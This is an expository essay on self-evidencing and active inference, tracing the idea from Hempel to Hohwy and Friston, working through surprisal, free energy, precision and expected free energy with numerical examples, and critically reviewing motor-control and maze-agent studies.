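# Self-evidencing behaviour: do agents act to make their observations match their prior expectations?

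## What does it mean for an agent to be self-evidencing?

In the philosophy of mind and theoretical neuroscience, an agent is self-evidencing if it perceives and acts in ways that make its observations evidence for its own model of itself and the world. Suppose someone expects to be drinking coffee but tastes plain hot water. She can conclude that she is not drinking coffee, or she can make some. If she makes the coffee, her next sip tastes as her model predicted, and the taste is evidence for the model.

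The usual account of the woman's purpose is that she values coffee and acts to get what she values. The self-evidencing account explains her behaviour by her expectations instead. She acts until her observations match what her model makes probable, and the explanation needs no separate quantity for how good coffee is. "Agent" here means anything that takes in observations and does something in response, including people, animals, robots and programs.

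Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed the free energy principle, the claim that any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings can be described as minimising surprisal (roughly, the improbability of what it observes). Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher at Monash University, called the resulting picture of the mind "self-evidencing", a term he took from an older debate about scientific explanation.

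### Where the term comes from

The philosopher Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), held that to explain an event is to show, from general laws and particular facts, that the event was to be expected. A good explanation could therefore have served as a prediction if someone had known the facts in time. Michael Scriven had objected that some good explanations could not have served as predictions. If a man kills his unfaithful wife, we may explain the killing by his intense jealousy, but we know the jealousy was intense enough only because he killed her. Hempel replied that this didn't refute his thesis, which claimed only that the explanation could have served as a prediction if its premises had been known beforehand. He called such explanations self-evidencing because the event explained is "an indispensable part of the only available evidential support" for one of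 the explanation's own premises.

His more everyday example is about washing up. Someone takes glass tumblers out of hot suds and stands them upside down on a plate, and soap bubbles swell out from under the rims and then shrink back. The explanation is that the glass warms the cool air trapped inside, which expands and pushes out a film of soap between rim and plate. The bubbles shrink when everything cools. Practically the only evidence for the film is that bubbles came out. Similarly, hydrogen and calcium in a star's atmosphere explain the dark lines in its spectrum, and those lines may be the only evidence for the hydrogen and calcium.

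Hempel showed that such an explanation need not be circular, even though it looks that way. Anyone who asks why the bubbles appeared already grants that they did, so the explanation does not try to prove it. It would be circular only if someone used it to establish that the bubbles appeared. A self-evidencing explanation can also have strong support. If accepted theory implies that those dark lines occur only when those elements are present, the lines are very strong evidence that the elements are there. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, called the circularity benign and built on it. In his view, scientists commonly accept a hypothesis because it would explain the observations, and the observations support it for the same reason.

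In *The self-evidencing brain* (*Noûs*, 2014; in print 2016), Hohwy extended the pattern from scientists to brains. He started from the theory that the brain's only function is to reduce the error between the sensory input it predicts and the input it gets. A model that explains away its input this way gathers evidence for itself, as the soap-film hypothesis does. Hohwy then identified the model with the agent, quoting Friston's 2010 statement of the free energy principle that minimising surprise is "the same as maximizing the sensory evidence for an agent's existence". Friston said this holds if we regard the agent as a model of its world. That condition matters a great deal, because Hempel's soap film was a hypothesis that someone held and nobody thought the hypothesis was itself alive.

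Hohwy also adapted an example of Lipton's to show a limit of such a model. You see a footprint in the snow and infer a burglar. The burglar explains the footprint, and the footprint is your evidence for the burglar. If a friend suggests that hoaxers made the print, you can't answer her by pointing to your belief in the burglar, because that belief rests only on the print. You need independent evidence. You may well find some for a single footprint, but a brain has no evidence independent of its sensory input as a whole, so Hohwy concluded that the mind sits behind an "evidentiary boundary" and can only infer what lies beyond it.

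Action enters his account when you walk to the window to look for the footprint that your burglar hypothesis predicts. That footprint was already there, whereas the woman in the kitchen makes the coffee whose taste supports her model. A detective who pressed a boot into the snow would be faking evidence. The woman isn't faking evidence, because her model is partly about herself. It predicts that she will do what it takes to be drinking coffee, and making coffee helps make that prediction true. Self-evidencing as a theory of purpose therefore needs a model that includes the agent's own conduct, which Hempel's account did not require.

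Hohwy's later book, *The self-evidencing agent* (MIT Press, 2026), applies the notion to rationality, the self, consciousness and meaning in life. On its web page for the book, Penguin Random House summarises Hohwy's view that a human agent is someone who actively seeks out sensory evidence for their own model of themselves and the world. In the book, the "self" in "self-evidencing" refers in the first instance to the loop in which a model explains an observation that then supports that same model, not to a person or an ego.

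The idea that creatures act to get the input they expect has a forerunner in cybernetics, the study of feedback and control that took shape in the 1940s. William T. Powers, a control engineer, built a theory of behaviour on negative feedback. *The Control of Perception and the Construction of Reality* states the theory's central claim, that living organisms "behave to control perceptions". On this view, a driver varies her steering with the wind and the slope of the road to keep her view of the road steady, rather than making a fixed series of movements.

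### Surprisal and model evidence

A generative model is an agent's probability model of how hidden states of the world, including the agent's own body and actions, produce its observations. It combines a prior, the probability of each hidden state before the observation, with a likelihood, the probability of each observation given each hidden state.

Suppose the woman's model allows for just two hidden states: the mug holds coffee, or it holds hot water. Her prior for coffee is 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for water. Coffee tastes of coffee with probability 0.95 (she may have a cold), and water seems to with probability 0.05. The probability that the model gives to a coffee taste is the sum over both ways in which the taste could come about:

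*p*(coffee taste) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

That number is the model evidence when she tastes coffee, which is the probability the model assigns to her observation. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the evidence, so higher evidence means lower surprisal. With natural logarithms, a coffee taste has a surprisal of −ln 0.86, or about 0.15. A watery taste has the remaining probability, 0.14, and a surprisal of about 1.97.

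Surprisal is a property of an observation under a model, not the feeling of surprise. If a second person has the opposite prior, 0.1 for coffee, the same coffee taste has a probability of 0.14 and a surprisal of 1.97. No model can make every observation unsurprising, because probabilities sum to one, so a model that makes coffee likely must make something else unlikely. In this sense, having a model commits an agent to some observations over others.

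Now the woman tastes water. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, her probability that the mug holds coffee drops from 0.9 to 0.045 / 0.14, or about 0.32. The surprisal of the sip she has taken stays at 1.97, but if the contents of the mug have not changed, another watery sip now has a surprisal of only 0.41. She could also revise the model itself by lowering the 0.9, which would make sense if the mug held hot water morning after morning. Or she could make coffee, in which case her next sip will very probably taste of coffee, which has a surprisal of 0.15 under the model she started with.

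All three responses bring her model and her observations closer together, but only making coffee preserves her original expectation. An expectation can therefore work as a goal only if something keeps the agent from giving it up when the evidence goes against it. In the literature, this depends on how much weight the agent gives to its predictions and how much to its senses.

In the book, Hohwy defines self-evidencing technically as maximising model evidence by minimising free energy. Free energy here is variational free energy, a computable upper bound on surprisal. An agent needs this bound because a realistic model has far too many hidden states to compute the sum above. Most worked-out examples of self-evidencing agents belong to active inference, the family of models and algorithms in which perception, learning and action all minimise free energy.

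### Reward and expected return

The account of purpose that self-evidencing competes with is reward maximisation, the standard framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards how to act. A reward is a number that scores an outcome for the agent, higher for better. Rewards come one after another as the agent acts, and their total is the return:

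*R* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the reward at the first step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Since the agent does not know what will happen, it uses the expected return, the average of *R* over the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state the agent may be in, and a reward maximiser looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

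In these terms, the coffee drinker's walk to the kitchen has a reward of −1 because it is a nuisance. Coffee has a reward of 10, there is a 0.9 chance that the jar has coffee in it, and γ is 0.9. The expected return of going is −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10) = 7.1, so she goes if staying put has a return of 0.

She goes to the kitchen on either account, so watching her would not show which one is right. The accounts differ in what makes her go. In one, it is the score she gives coffee, which does not depend on how likely she thinks coffee is. In the other, it is the probability her model gives to the taste of coffee, which has to serve as her standard for what should happen. Whether the score and the probability are different things or the same thing in two notations is one of the main disputes about active inference.

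### Description, brains and machines

People who write about self-evidencing make at least three claims, often in the same paragraph, and evidence for one may not support another.

The descriptive claim is that one can describe agents as raising the evidence for a model, whatever goes on inside them. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston says roughly that the brain looks "as if" it is making sense of its input under a generative model, where "as if" stands for a mathematical equivalence that allows several interpretations. Physics has many such descriptions. For example, a marble in a bowl ends up where its potential energy is lowest, without working out where that is. Hohwy compares the free energy principle to the principle of least action. He writes that one develops it by conceptual analysis and mathematics, starting from what it takes for a self-organising thing to exist, and that it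 is not an empirical law that observations confirm to some degree.

The mechanistic claim is that brains actually work by using a generative model and the errors in its predictions. As Hohwy describes it in his 2014 paper, each level of the cortex sends predictions to the level below and receives back only the part of the signal that the predictions missed. Movement begins when the sensorimotor system predicts the bodily sensations that the movement would bring, and reflexes then fulfil the prediction. This claim could turn out to be false, because neuroscientists might not find the error signals or might find them doing some other job. Hohwy assumed the theory in that paper without arguing for it, though he spoke of mounting evidence in its favour. He is more guarded in his book, where he calls the signs promising but says "the empirical jury is still out".

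The meaning of "self-evidencing" changed between the 2014 paper and the 2026 book. It first followed from a hypothesis about brains, but now follows from an a priori argument about existence. Hohwy adds that it would make no sense to say that some organisms evolved self-evidencing and others did not, though one could sensibly say this of a mechanism in the cortex. A brain scan that supports the mechanism therefore doesn't support the principle as Hohwy now states it, and the principle, if it is sound, doesn't determine how any particular neuron behaves.

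The design claim is that engineers should build artificial agents on this plan. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024) argues for it at length, and defines intelligence as the capacity to accumulate evidence for a generative model of one's sensed world. On this account, a system raises model evidence by updating its beliefs when it perceives and its parameters when it learns. It acts by choosing what it expects to raise model evidence further, on the assumption that the model encodes preferences as prior beliefs. One of the paper's headings is "Model evidence is all you need". All of the authors list an affiliation with VERSES, a company that builds on active inference, so they have an interest in the claim being accepted.

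Their argument for the design claim also shows why the claims should be kept separate. They hold that everything that exists, "from rocks to rockstars", can be described as engaging in inference, and conclude that the next generation of AI systems must have explicit beliefs about the world. But if the description fits everything, it also fits a program that maximises reward, so it gives an engineer no reason to prefer one design to another. The design claim needs separate evidence from building agents with explicit beliefs and comparing them with the alternatives on the same tasks.

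### What "no reward signal" can mean

Proponents offer self-evidencing as an account of purpose that needs no reward, but "needs no reward" can also mean more than one thing. A reward signal is a number that scores how good an outcome is. It may come from the environment, be part of the objective the agent optimises, or be computed inside the agent, and an agent can lack it in one of these places but have it in another.

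An agent has no reward from the environment if nothing outside it gives it a score. A robot that fetches coffee without anyone rating the result meets this condition, but a program that plays a video game and reads the points off the screen doesn't. The condition is easy to meet, and probably every animal meets it, however its brain works. Sugar, for example, reaches the tongue as molecules, and any number that scores it must come from the animal's own nervous system.

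An agent has no reward in its objective if no term in the quantity it optimises ranks outcomes as better or worse. A system built only to predict the next frame of a video would meet this condition, but it is much less clear that an active inference agent does. Such an agent scores its plans by expected free energy, which Friston and colleagues rearrange into expected information gain and expected value, where the value of an outcome is the logarithm of the agent's preference for it. The designer of a coffee robot would have to write in a preference for coffee or arrange for the robot to learn one. That preference would then influence what the robot does, even though no one outside the robot gives it a reward.

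The most demanding condition is that nothing inside the agent computes a reward. This condition can fail even when the other two hold. A nervous system might turn taste and blood sugar into a running score and learn from it, though no score came from the world and no designer specified one. Conversely, engineers can train a program on rewards and then switch the rewards off, which may leave a rule that maps states to actions and evaluates nothing as it runs, although rewards shaped every part of it. To find out whether an agent computes a reward internally, a researcher has to examine the activity of its neurons or the variables of its program, because behaviour such as a trip to the kitchen looks the same either way.

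## How can acting make a prediction come true?

A self-evidencing agent can rarely compute its surprisal, so it lowers variational free energy instead. It can do this by changing its beliefs or by acting to change what it observes.

### A bound the agent can compute

Write *s* for the hidden state of the world, *o* for the observation, and *q*(*s*) for the agent's current belief, meaning the probability it gives to each hidden state at that moment. Bayes' rule fixes the belief it ought to have, *p*(*s*|*o*), the probability of each state given the observation. Free energy is the surprisal plus a penalty for the distance between the two:

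*F* = KL[*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s*|*o*)] − ln *p*(*o*)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of ln *q*(*s*) − ln *p*(*s*|*o*), weighted by *q*. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so free energy is never lower than surprisal.

So far this looks like no help, because the agent can compute neither *p*(*s*|*o*) nor *p*(*o*). But adding their logarithms amounts to multiplying them, and their product is the joint probability of state and observation. That equals the prior times the likelihood, *p*(*s*) × *p*(*o*|*s*), and the agent's generative model contains both. Substituting them and regrouping gives:

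*F* = KL[*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s*)] − E[ln *p*(*o*|*s*)]

E denotes the average under *q*. The KL term, called complexity, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. The average, called accuracy, is higher when the belief makes the observation more probable. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy, so the best belief explains the observation without moving further from the prior than necessary.

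The woman who expected coffee with probability 0.9 tasted water. If she sticks to 0.9, complexity is zero but accuracy is −2.70, so her free energy is 2.70. If she lowers the probability to 0.32, as Bayes' rule requires, complexity rises to 0.97 and accuracy improves to −1.00. Her free energy then falls to 1.97, which equals the surprisal of tasting water and is the lowest value she can reach by changing her belief.

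Perception can lower free energy no further because it changes only *q*, whereas action changes *o*. Complexity does not depend on *o*, so action can lower free energy only through accuracy, by bringing about observations that the agent's current belief makes probable. If the woman had become certain that the mug held water, then making coffee would at first raise her free energy, because the taste of coffee would contradict her belief.

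Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, describe perception and action with a pair of equations. In one, the brain activity that encodes the agent's expectations changes to reduce free energy, and in the other, action does. The equations are coupled because the agent's actions depend on its expectations and affect what it senses. Both equations apply to observations as they come in. To choose between plans, an agent has to score observations it has not made yet, which requires a different quantity, expected free energy.

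### What precision does

Suppose an agent's model expects a body temperature of 37 °C with a precision of 4. Precision is inverse variance, so this is a standard deviation of half a degree. The agent's one temperature sensor has a precision of 1, and it reads 35. If both uncertainties follow the normal distribution, the best belief is the average of the two figures, weighted by precision:

(4 × 37 + 1 × 35) / 5 = 36.6

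Apart from constants that do not depend on the temperatures, free energy is half the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by its precision:

*F* = ½ [4 × (36.6 − 37)² + 1 × (35 − 36.6)²] = 1.6

The agent can't lower its free energy any further by changing its belief, but if it shivers and the reading goes up, free energy falls again. We can call the rate of this fall, per degree on the sensor, the pull on action. It is the sensor's precision times the gap between belief and reading, here 1 × 1.6 = 1.6. The free energy is also 1.6, but the two are equal only because the reading is two degrees below 37. At a reading of 36, the belief is 36.8, free energy is 0.4 and the pull is 0.8. At 37, free energy and the pull are both zero.

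Swapping the precisions, so that the expectation has a precision of 1 and the sensor 4, moves the belief to 35.4. Free energy is still 1.6, and so is the pull, since 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. This agent thinks it is cold and the first thinks it is nearly warm enough, but both have the same drive to shiver. Free energy is unchanged because, at the best belief, it equals surprisal, which depends on how far the reading is from 37 and on the total variance. The total variance is 1/4 + 1 = 1.25 in both cases.

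So swapping the precisions changes what the agent believes in the meantime, but not how hard it is driven to act. Changing only one of them affects the drive. If the expectation keeps its precision of 4 and the sensor's drops to 0.1, the belief settles at about 36.95, and the pull is only about 0.2. This agent hardly trusts its thermometer, so it believes it is warm and barely shivers.

The agent could lower free energy in two other ways without warming its body. It could revise its expected temperature of 37°C, and it would then have no reason to shiver. It could also hold something warm against the sensor, because the formula contains the sensor's reading and not the body's temperature. This would be harder in a model with several sensors, since warming one would make its reading disagree with the others.

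### Predicted sensations instead of commands

An agent has to move its muscles to shiver or make coffee, and it isn't obvious how a prediction could move them. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012) propose in *Predictions not commands* that, in animals, reflexes produce the movement. On their account, the motor cortex sends down a prediction of proprioceptive input rather than instructions to the muscles. Proprioceptive input comes from muscles, tendons and joints, and lets us sense where our limbs are.

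When a person lifts a cup, the motor cortex sends the spinal cord a prediction of the sensory input that the rising arm would produce. The spinal cord compares this prediction with the actual input from stretch receptors in the muscles. The difference, called the prediction error, acts as the motor command. It excites the alpha motor neurons, which make the muscle fibres contract until the error is gone.

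The knee-jerk reflex uses the same circuit as voluntary movement. When a doctor's hammer stretches the tendon, receptors in the muscle fire, and the muscle contracts until they return to their earlier state. The hammer changes the input while the prediction stays the same. In a voluntary movement, the prediction changes first, and the reflex brings the input into line with it. The prediction here is only a signal in nerve fibres, and whether it counts as a belief in the ordinary sense is a separate question.

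The idea has precursors besides Powers's theory that behaviour controls perception. More than half a century before Adams and colleagues, Merton proposed that the brain sets a desired muscle length and leaves the stretch reflex to reach it. He thought the brain did this through the gamma motor neurons, which adjust the sensitivity of the stretch receptors. His hypothesis failed because gamma and alpha motor neurons turned out to fire together, not one after the other, and the stretch reflex turned out to be too weak to account for the forces that muscles produce. In its successor, threshold control theory, the brain sets the muscle length at which the reflex begins to act, and the limb's resting position also depends on the load. Adams and colleagues also leave the reflexes to carry out the movement, but in their version the brain predicts its whole course, including its speed and acceleration.

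The weakness of the reflex is a problem for Adams and colleagues too. They suggest that the brain sends down two sorts of prediction, one of the input and one of how precise it will be, and that the second turns the strength of the reflex up or down. Some cells in the motor cortex connect directly to motor neurons, and they have the most influence on the small muscles of the hand, where the spinal reflex is weakest. Adams and colleagues propose that most of these cells adjust precision. This is a reasonable guess, but when they made it, nobody had shown that any of these cells connect to gamma neurons, as part of the proposal requires.

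### Why evidence of stillness has to count for less

Just before an arm movement starts, the motor cortex predicts the sensations of a moving arm, but the sensory input is that of an arm at rest. Moving would remove this error, but so would dropping the prediction, as normally happens in perception when a prediction is wrong. To move, the agent has to temporarily give less weight to the evidence that it is not moving.

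In the temperature example, turning down the sensor would have backfired because it also weakened the drive to shiver. Adams and colleagues avoid this problem by supposing that the nervous system computes the error twice. The error in the spinal cord drives movement, a separate error in the brain corrects beliefs, and each has its own gain.

We can split the temperature error in the same way. We keep the precision of the expectation at 4 and the gain on the error that drives shivering at 1, and vary only the weight of the error that corrects the belief. With a weight of 16, the belief drops to 35.4 and the pull is 0.4. With a weight of 0.1, the belief stays at about 36.95 and the pull is about 1.95. An agent built like this shivers harder the less the cold reading changes its belief.

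Brown and colleagues simulated the start of a movement. Their simulated subject sensed the force of its own pressing through both proprioception and touch, and outside forces through touch alone. It had a prior belief that it was about to press, and a parameter set how far its sensory precision fell as it pressed. With this parameter at 6, the subject pressed as predicted. At 2, it concluded with confidence that nothing was happening, and its action was "profoundly suppressed". Over a range of settings, force grew gradually as the prior became more precise relative to the senses, reaching about half its maximum where the two were equally precise. The paper also puts that midpoint at 2, which is hard to reconcile with its description of 2 as a failure to move, so the simulations are better evidence for a gradual effect than for a sharp threshold.

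Brown and colleagues connect this loss of precision with sensory attenuation, the finding that people feel the effects of their own movements less strongly than the same sensations from another source, which is why they can hardly tickle themselves. Shergill and colleagues measured it with a force-matching task, in which people feel a reference force and then reproduce it, either by pressing directly on their own body or by controlling a robot that presses. People use more force when they press directly, as if their own push felt weaker than it was. Other researchers have found weaker responses to self-produced sensations in the cerebellum and the thalamus.

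The simulated subject made the same mistake in the force-matching task, and its results closely match the human data, but the match depends on an assumption about what people report. With sensory precision turned down, the subject's estimate of its own force was still about right, only less certain. Brown and colleagues assumed that people report an intensity at the lower end of a 90% confidence interval, so a less certain estimate counted as a weaker sensation. They acknowledge that few experiments had directly tested whether uncertainty makes a stimulus feel weaker. If people report their best estimate instead, most of the illusion disappears from the simulation.

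People with schizophrenia show less attenuation and match forces more accurately than others. Among healthy people, those with less attenuation tend to have more delusional beliefs. To reproduce this, Brown and colleagues removed most of the attenuation from their simulated subject. They also made its prior beliefs more precise, because otherwise it could not have moved. The subject then matched forces accurately, but it also inferred that an outside force was pushing back whenever it pressed. Brown and colleagues compare this with the delusion that someone else controls one's actions, though they admit that linking the opposing force to paranoia stretches the argument.

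The same mechanism would explain why skilled athletes sometimes seize up when they think about how they are moving. In this theory, attending to a sensation means raising its precision, but the brain has to lower that precision to produce a movement.

### Commands and costs

The standard account of movement comes from engineering. Franklin and Wolpert (2011), in *Computational Mechanisms of Sensorimotor Control*, list noise, delays and redundancy (there are many ways to make the same movement) among the problems the motor system must solve. They review optimal feedback control as one solution. A cost function assigns a number to each possible movement, for instance by adding up error and effort, and a controller issues the commands with the lowest expected cost, given an estimate of where the limbs are. In many versions, an inverse model computes which command will produce a desired result,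 and a forward model uses a copy of the command to predict the sensations it will produce.

In active inference, the forward model and the reflexes together produce movement, without a separate inverse model in the cortex. A prior belief about how the movement will go replaces the cost function. Adams and colleagues take the argument about costs from a 2011 paper by Friston. Their example is handwriting, which they think is hard to explain as minimising a cost. Friston and others simulated handwriting by giving an agent the prior belief that an invisible moving target would attract its finger.

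This makes the last step in the spinal cord simple, but the brain still has to turn a path through space into the sensations that each muscle would produce along the way, and something has to supply the belief about the path. A cost function has an advantage here because it can explain why a person takes one path and not another. In a well-known success for optimal control, which Adams and colleagues acknowledge, Todorov and Jordan showed that a controller that corrects only the deviations that affect the task reproduces how people's movements vary in respects that don't affect it.

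Both accounts can explain a smooth reach for a cup, so telling them apart requires evidence about the signals inside the nervous system. Adams and colleagues looked for that evidence in anatomy. In the visual system, connections that run up from the eye tend to drive the cells they reach, while connections that run back down tend to modulate how cells respond to other input. According to the theory that the brain works by prediction, the upward connections carry errors and the downward ones carry predictions. The motor cortex's downward connections should therefore modulate their targets if they carry predictions and drive them if they carry commands.

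Much of the published anatomy they reviewed fits. Stimulating a sensory area in monkeys produced responses in 90% of the cells recorded in the motor cortex. Stimulating the premotor cortex, which they place higher in the hierarchy, did so in only 30%, even though more cells project from there. In another experiment, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which can support modulatory effects, affected about 55% of the motor cells that responded to a higher motor area, but only 10% of those that responded to sensory cortex.

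One of Adams and colleagues' tests did not give the result they expected. Downward connections in sensory cortex start mainly in the deep layers, but in the motor system the connections in both directions start largely in the upper layers. They reply that a larger share of the upward connections than of the downward ones still starts in the upper layers, and they concede that their classification needs "some minor adjustment of the criteria".

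I would put more weight on a different problem.

The comparison assumes that a motor command must drive its target the same way whatever the limb's posture. But a feedback controller computes its commands from an estimate of the limb's position, so its signals should change with posture too.

The same doubt affects the stimulation experiments. Half a second of stimulation at one point in a monkey's motor cortex moved its arm to a particular place from any starting position, as if the signal encoded the goal rather than the muscle contractions. But stimulation that long is unnatural and can override the cortex's normal activity. Raptis and colleagues applied identical magnetic pulses to people's motor cortex and got different patterns of muscle activity depending on whether the wrist was bent or extended. Adams and colleagues take this as evidence against an inverse model in the cortex, but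 grant that input from the wrist might have changed the signal the cortex sent.

In the forward-model account of sensory attenuation, the brain compares a sensation with the one it predicted from its own command, and a good match makes the sensation feel weaker. Brown and colleagues object that people also feel outside stimuli less strongly while they move, although the brain could not have predicted those stimuli from its commands. Attenuation can also begin up to 400 milliseconds before the movement. A general drop in sensory precision explains both findings. A defender of forward models could answer that one process cancels predicted sensations and another dampens all touch around the time of a movement.

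The claim that movement requires attenuation is also hard to refute. People with schizophrenia attenuate less and still move, which Brown and colleagues explain by proposing that their prior beliefs are more precise. Without an independent measure of that precision, the theory is compatible with either result. Brown and colleagues make one prediction that is easier to refute, which is that patients with functional movement disorders should show no force-matching illusion.

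Recordings of the input to the motor cortex could better distinguish active inference from optimal control. In active inference, this input consists of prediction errors, so it should fade when a movement goes exactly as predicted. In optimal control, it is an estimate of the body's state, which the controller needs however well the movement is going. Adams and colleagues also predict that the cells that send predictions to the spinal cord do not branch to sensorimotor cortex or the ventrolateral thalamus. They reason that the spinal cord needs predictions of input that is about to arrive, while the sensory areas need predictions that match input already delayed on its way up. They found no evidence against this, and tracing the cells' branches would test it.

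## How does such an agent choose between plans?

Variational free energy measures how well an agent's beliefs account for an observation it has already made. A woman deciding whether to look for coffee in the kitchen or walk to a café hasn't tasted anything yet, and what she tastes will depend on where she goes. To choose, she has to score each plan by the observations she predicts it will bring.

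### Expected free energy

She could average surprisal over those predicted observations, but she would have to decide which probabilities to use. If she used her forecast for each plan, the best plan would be the one with the most predictable outcome, whether or not it got her coffee. She needs to use the same probabilities for every plan. In active inference, these come from the preferred distribution, *C*, which gives high probability to the observations the agent acts to bring about.

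The score of a plan π is its expected free energy, *G*, where lower is better:

*G*(π) = E[ln *q*(*s*|π) − ln *q*(*s*|*o*,π) − ln *C*(*o*)]

Here *q*(*s*|π) is the agent's belief about the hidden state that the plan will lead to, and *q*(*s*|*o*,π) is what that belief would become if the agent observed *o*. E is the average over the states and observations that the agent predicts under the plan.

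The first two terms compare the agent's belief before and after the observation. Together they average to minus the information that the agent expects to gain about the hidden state, which is the plan's epistemic value. The last term is minus the expected log preference, so:

*G* = − epistemic value − expected log preference

Bayes' rule gives a second way to write the same quantity. The updated belief *q*(*s*|*o*,π) equals *p*(*o*|*s*) × *q*(*s*|π) / *q*(*o*|π), where *q*(*o*|π) is the agent's forecast of its observations. Substituting this into the definition cancels the beliefs about states and leaves:

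*G* = KL[*q*(*o*|π) ‖ *C*(*o*)] + E[H[*p*(*o*|*s*)]]

The divergence between forecast and preferences is the plan's risk. H is entropy, the average surprisal of a distribution. Its average here is the plan's ambiguity, which is how uncertain the observation would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. Risk plus ambiguity therefore equals minus the sum of epistemic value and expected log preference, but only if the agent updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule and its preferences are about observations, not hidden states.

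A softmax rule turns the scores into choice probabilities:

*P*(π) = exp(−*G*(π)) / Σ exp(−*G*(π′))

The sum runs over all the plans the agent is considering. Only differences in *G* matter, and a plan that scores 0.69 lower than another is twice as likely.

### A cue or an arm

Suppose a maze has a left arm and a right arm, and each is equally likely to be the correct one. The agent wins a reward with probability 0.9 in the correct arm and 0.1 in the wrong arm. A win is worth +2 and a loss −2. The agent can also visit a cue, which is worth 0 but shows for certain which arm is correct.

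These values are log preferences up to a constant. The four possible observations are a win, a loss, a cue pointing left and a cue pointing right. The exponentials of their values are 7.39, 0.14, 1 and 1, which add up to 9.52. We subtract ln 9.52, or 2.25, from each value so that the probabilities in *C* sum to one.

On its first move, the agent has a 50% chance of winning at either arm, so an arm is worth 0 on average, the same as the cue, but the agent would learn more from the cue. Its uncertainty about the correct side is ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), and the cue removes all of it. A win or loss at an arm leaves the agent 90% sure of the correct side, with 0.325 nats of uncertainty, so an arm removes only 0.368 nats.

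| First move | Expected log preference | Epistemic value | Risk | Ambiguity | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | −2.25 | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0 | 1.56 |
| Either arm | −2.25 | 0.37 | 1.56 | 0.33 | 1.89 |

The difference in *G* is 0.325, so the agent mildly favours the cue over each arm, by exp(0.325), or 1.38 to 1. With two arms, it visits the cue first only about 41% of the time, unless its designer multiplies *G* by a constant to strengthen its preferences. Once the agent has seen the cue, the correct arm is worth 1.6 and the wrong one −1.6, so it favours the correct arm by about 25 to 1.

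We could call the agent curious because the cue has more epistemic value, or averse to noise because the cue has less ambiguity. The arithmetic is the same under both descriptions, so we can't tell from the agent's choice which one is right. Epistemic value also doesn't depend on whether the information is useful. If the agent's model included tomorrow's weather, a cue that settled an even chance of rain would score the same 0.693 nats, though it wouldn't help the agent find the reward.

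### Three agents in a maze

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar maze to compare active inference with two alternatives. One top arm pays the agent $1,000 for each time step it spends there, and the other costs it $1,000. A cue at the bottom shows which arm pays. The agent starts in the middle and can make two moves. The payoffs are not noisy, so visiting either arm also reveals which one pays.

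According to Da Costa and colleagues, the active inference agent goes to the cue, then to the paying arm, and always ends with $1,000. An agent that maximises expected reward expects an average of $0 everywhere, so it makes its first move at random. An agent that maximises expected reward plus information gain always leaves the middle but has no preference between the cue and the arms, so it ends with $2,000, $1,000 or $0, each with probability one third.

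Da Costa and colleagues conclude that the active inference agent values information and avoids risk, while the reward-plus-information agent values information but does not avoid risk. They reason through each agent's choices and report no data from running the agents. By their figures, both agents earn $1,000 on average, but the active inference agent has the advantage of never gambling.

That advantage is doubtful. If preferences are about observations, maximising expected log preference plus information gain is the same as minimising *G*, so two of the three agents would be identical. Da Costa and colleagues can separate them because the agents' preferences are about hidden states, so *G* may be larger than the other expression. But the values they list give the cue and the arm equal risk. Risk is the negative entropy of the predicted states minus their expected log preference. Each option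 leads to two equally likely states, worth 0 each for the cue and 1,000 and −1,000 for the arm, so the entropies and the averages match. The agent would avoid the arm only if a loss counted for more than a win.

They point out that a designer could get the cautious behaviour from a reward maximiser by scoring the loss at −1,001 and the middle at −1. They object that this tuning is arbitrary, since −1,005 would work just as well, and that it becomes impractical in complex environments. By the arithmetic above, their active inference agent needs the same adjustment to the loss.

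The reward maximiser in this comparison also looks only one move ahead. In the noisy maze described earlier, an agent that planned both moves would visit the cue first for reward alone. It would expect 0 + 1.6 from visiting the cue and then the correct arm, compared with 0 + 1.28 from trying an arm first, then returning to it after a win or switching after a loss.

### Does the information term follow from free energy?

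The usual argument for *G* starts from the free energy principle. An agent that keeps its free energy low would be inconsistent if it expected to choose plans that raise it. The agent must therefore expect to choose plans that minimise its future free energy, which is what *G* is supposed to be.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute the last step. They write down what they consider the natural extension of variational free energy to future observations, which they call the free energy of the future, and compare it with *G*. If *b*(*o*,*s*) is a generative model biased towards the outcomes that the agent prefers, then:

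Free energy of the future = E[ln *q*(*s*|*o*,π) − ln *b*(*o*,*s*)]

*G* = E[ln *q*(*s*|π) − ln *b*(*o*,*s*)]

The formulas differ only in their first term. Variational free energy and the free energy of the future both use the agent's belief after the observation, while *G* uses its belief from before the observation. *G* therefore equals the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain. Information seeking comes from this subtraction, not from extending free energy forward in time.

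Millidge and colleagues also show that the free energy of the future, like variational free energy, splits into complexity minus accuracy. For future observations, complexity is the agent's expected information gain. Penalising complexity makes sense in perception, but in planning it favours plans from which the agent learns as little as possible.

In the maze, if the biased model gives each observation its preferred probability whatever the hidden state, the free energy of the future is 2.95 for the cue and 2.62 for an arm. The agent then favours the arm by 1.38 to 1, whereas an agent using *G* would favour the cue. If the biased model instead combines the preferences with the agent's correctly updated beliefs, as in the definition of *G*, both moves score 2.25. The agent is then indifferent to information rather than averse to it, but it still has no reason to visit the cue.

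The free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprisal, just as variational free energy is on surprisal. *G* is normally a lower bound, because it subtracts the information gain. An agent can lower *G* by gaining information without making its observations any more probable under its preferences. An agent that minimises *G* therefore does more than seek evidence for its model.

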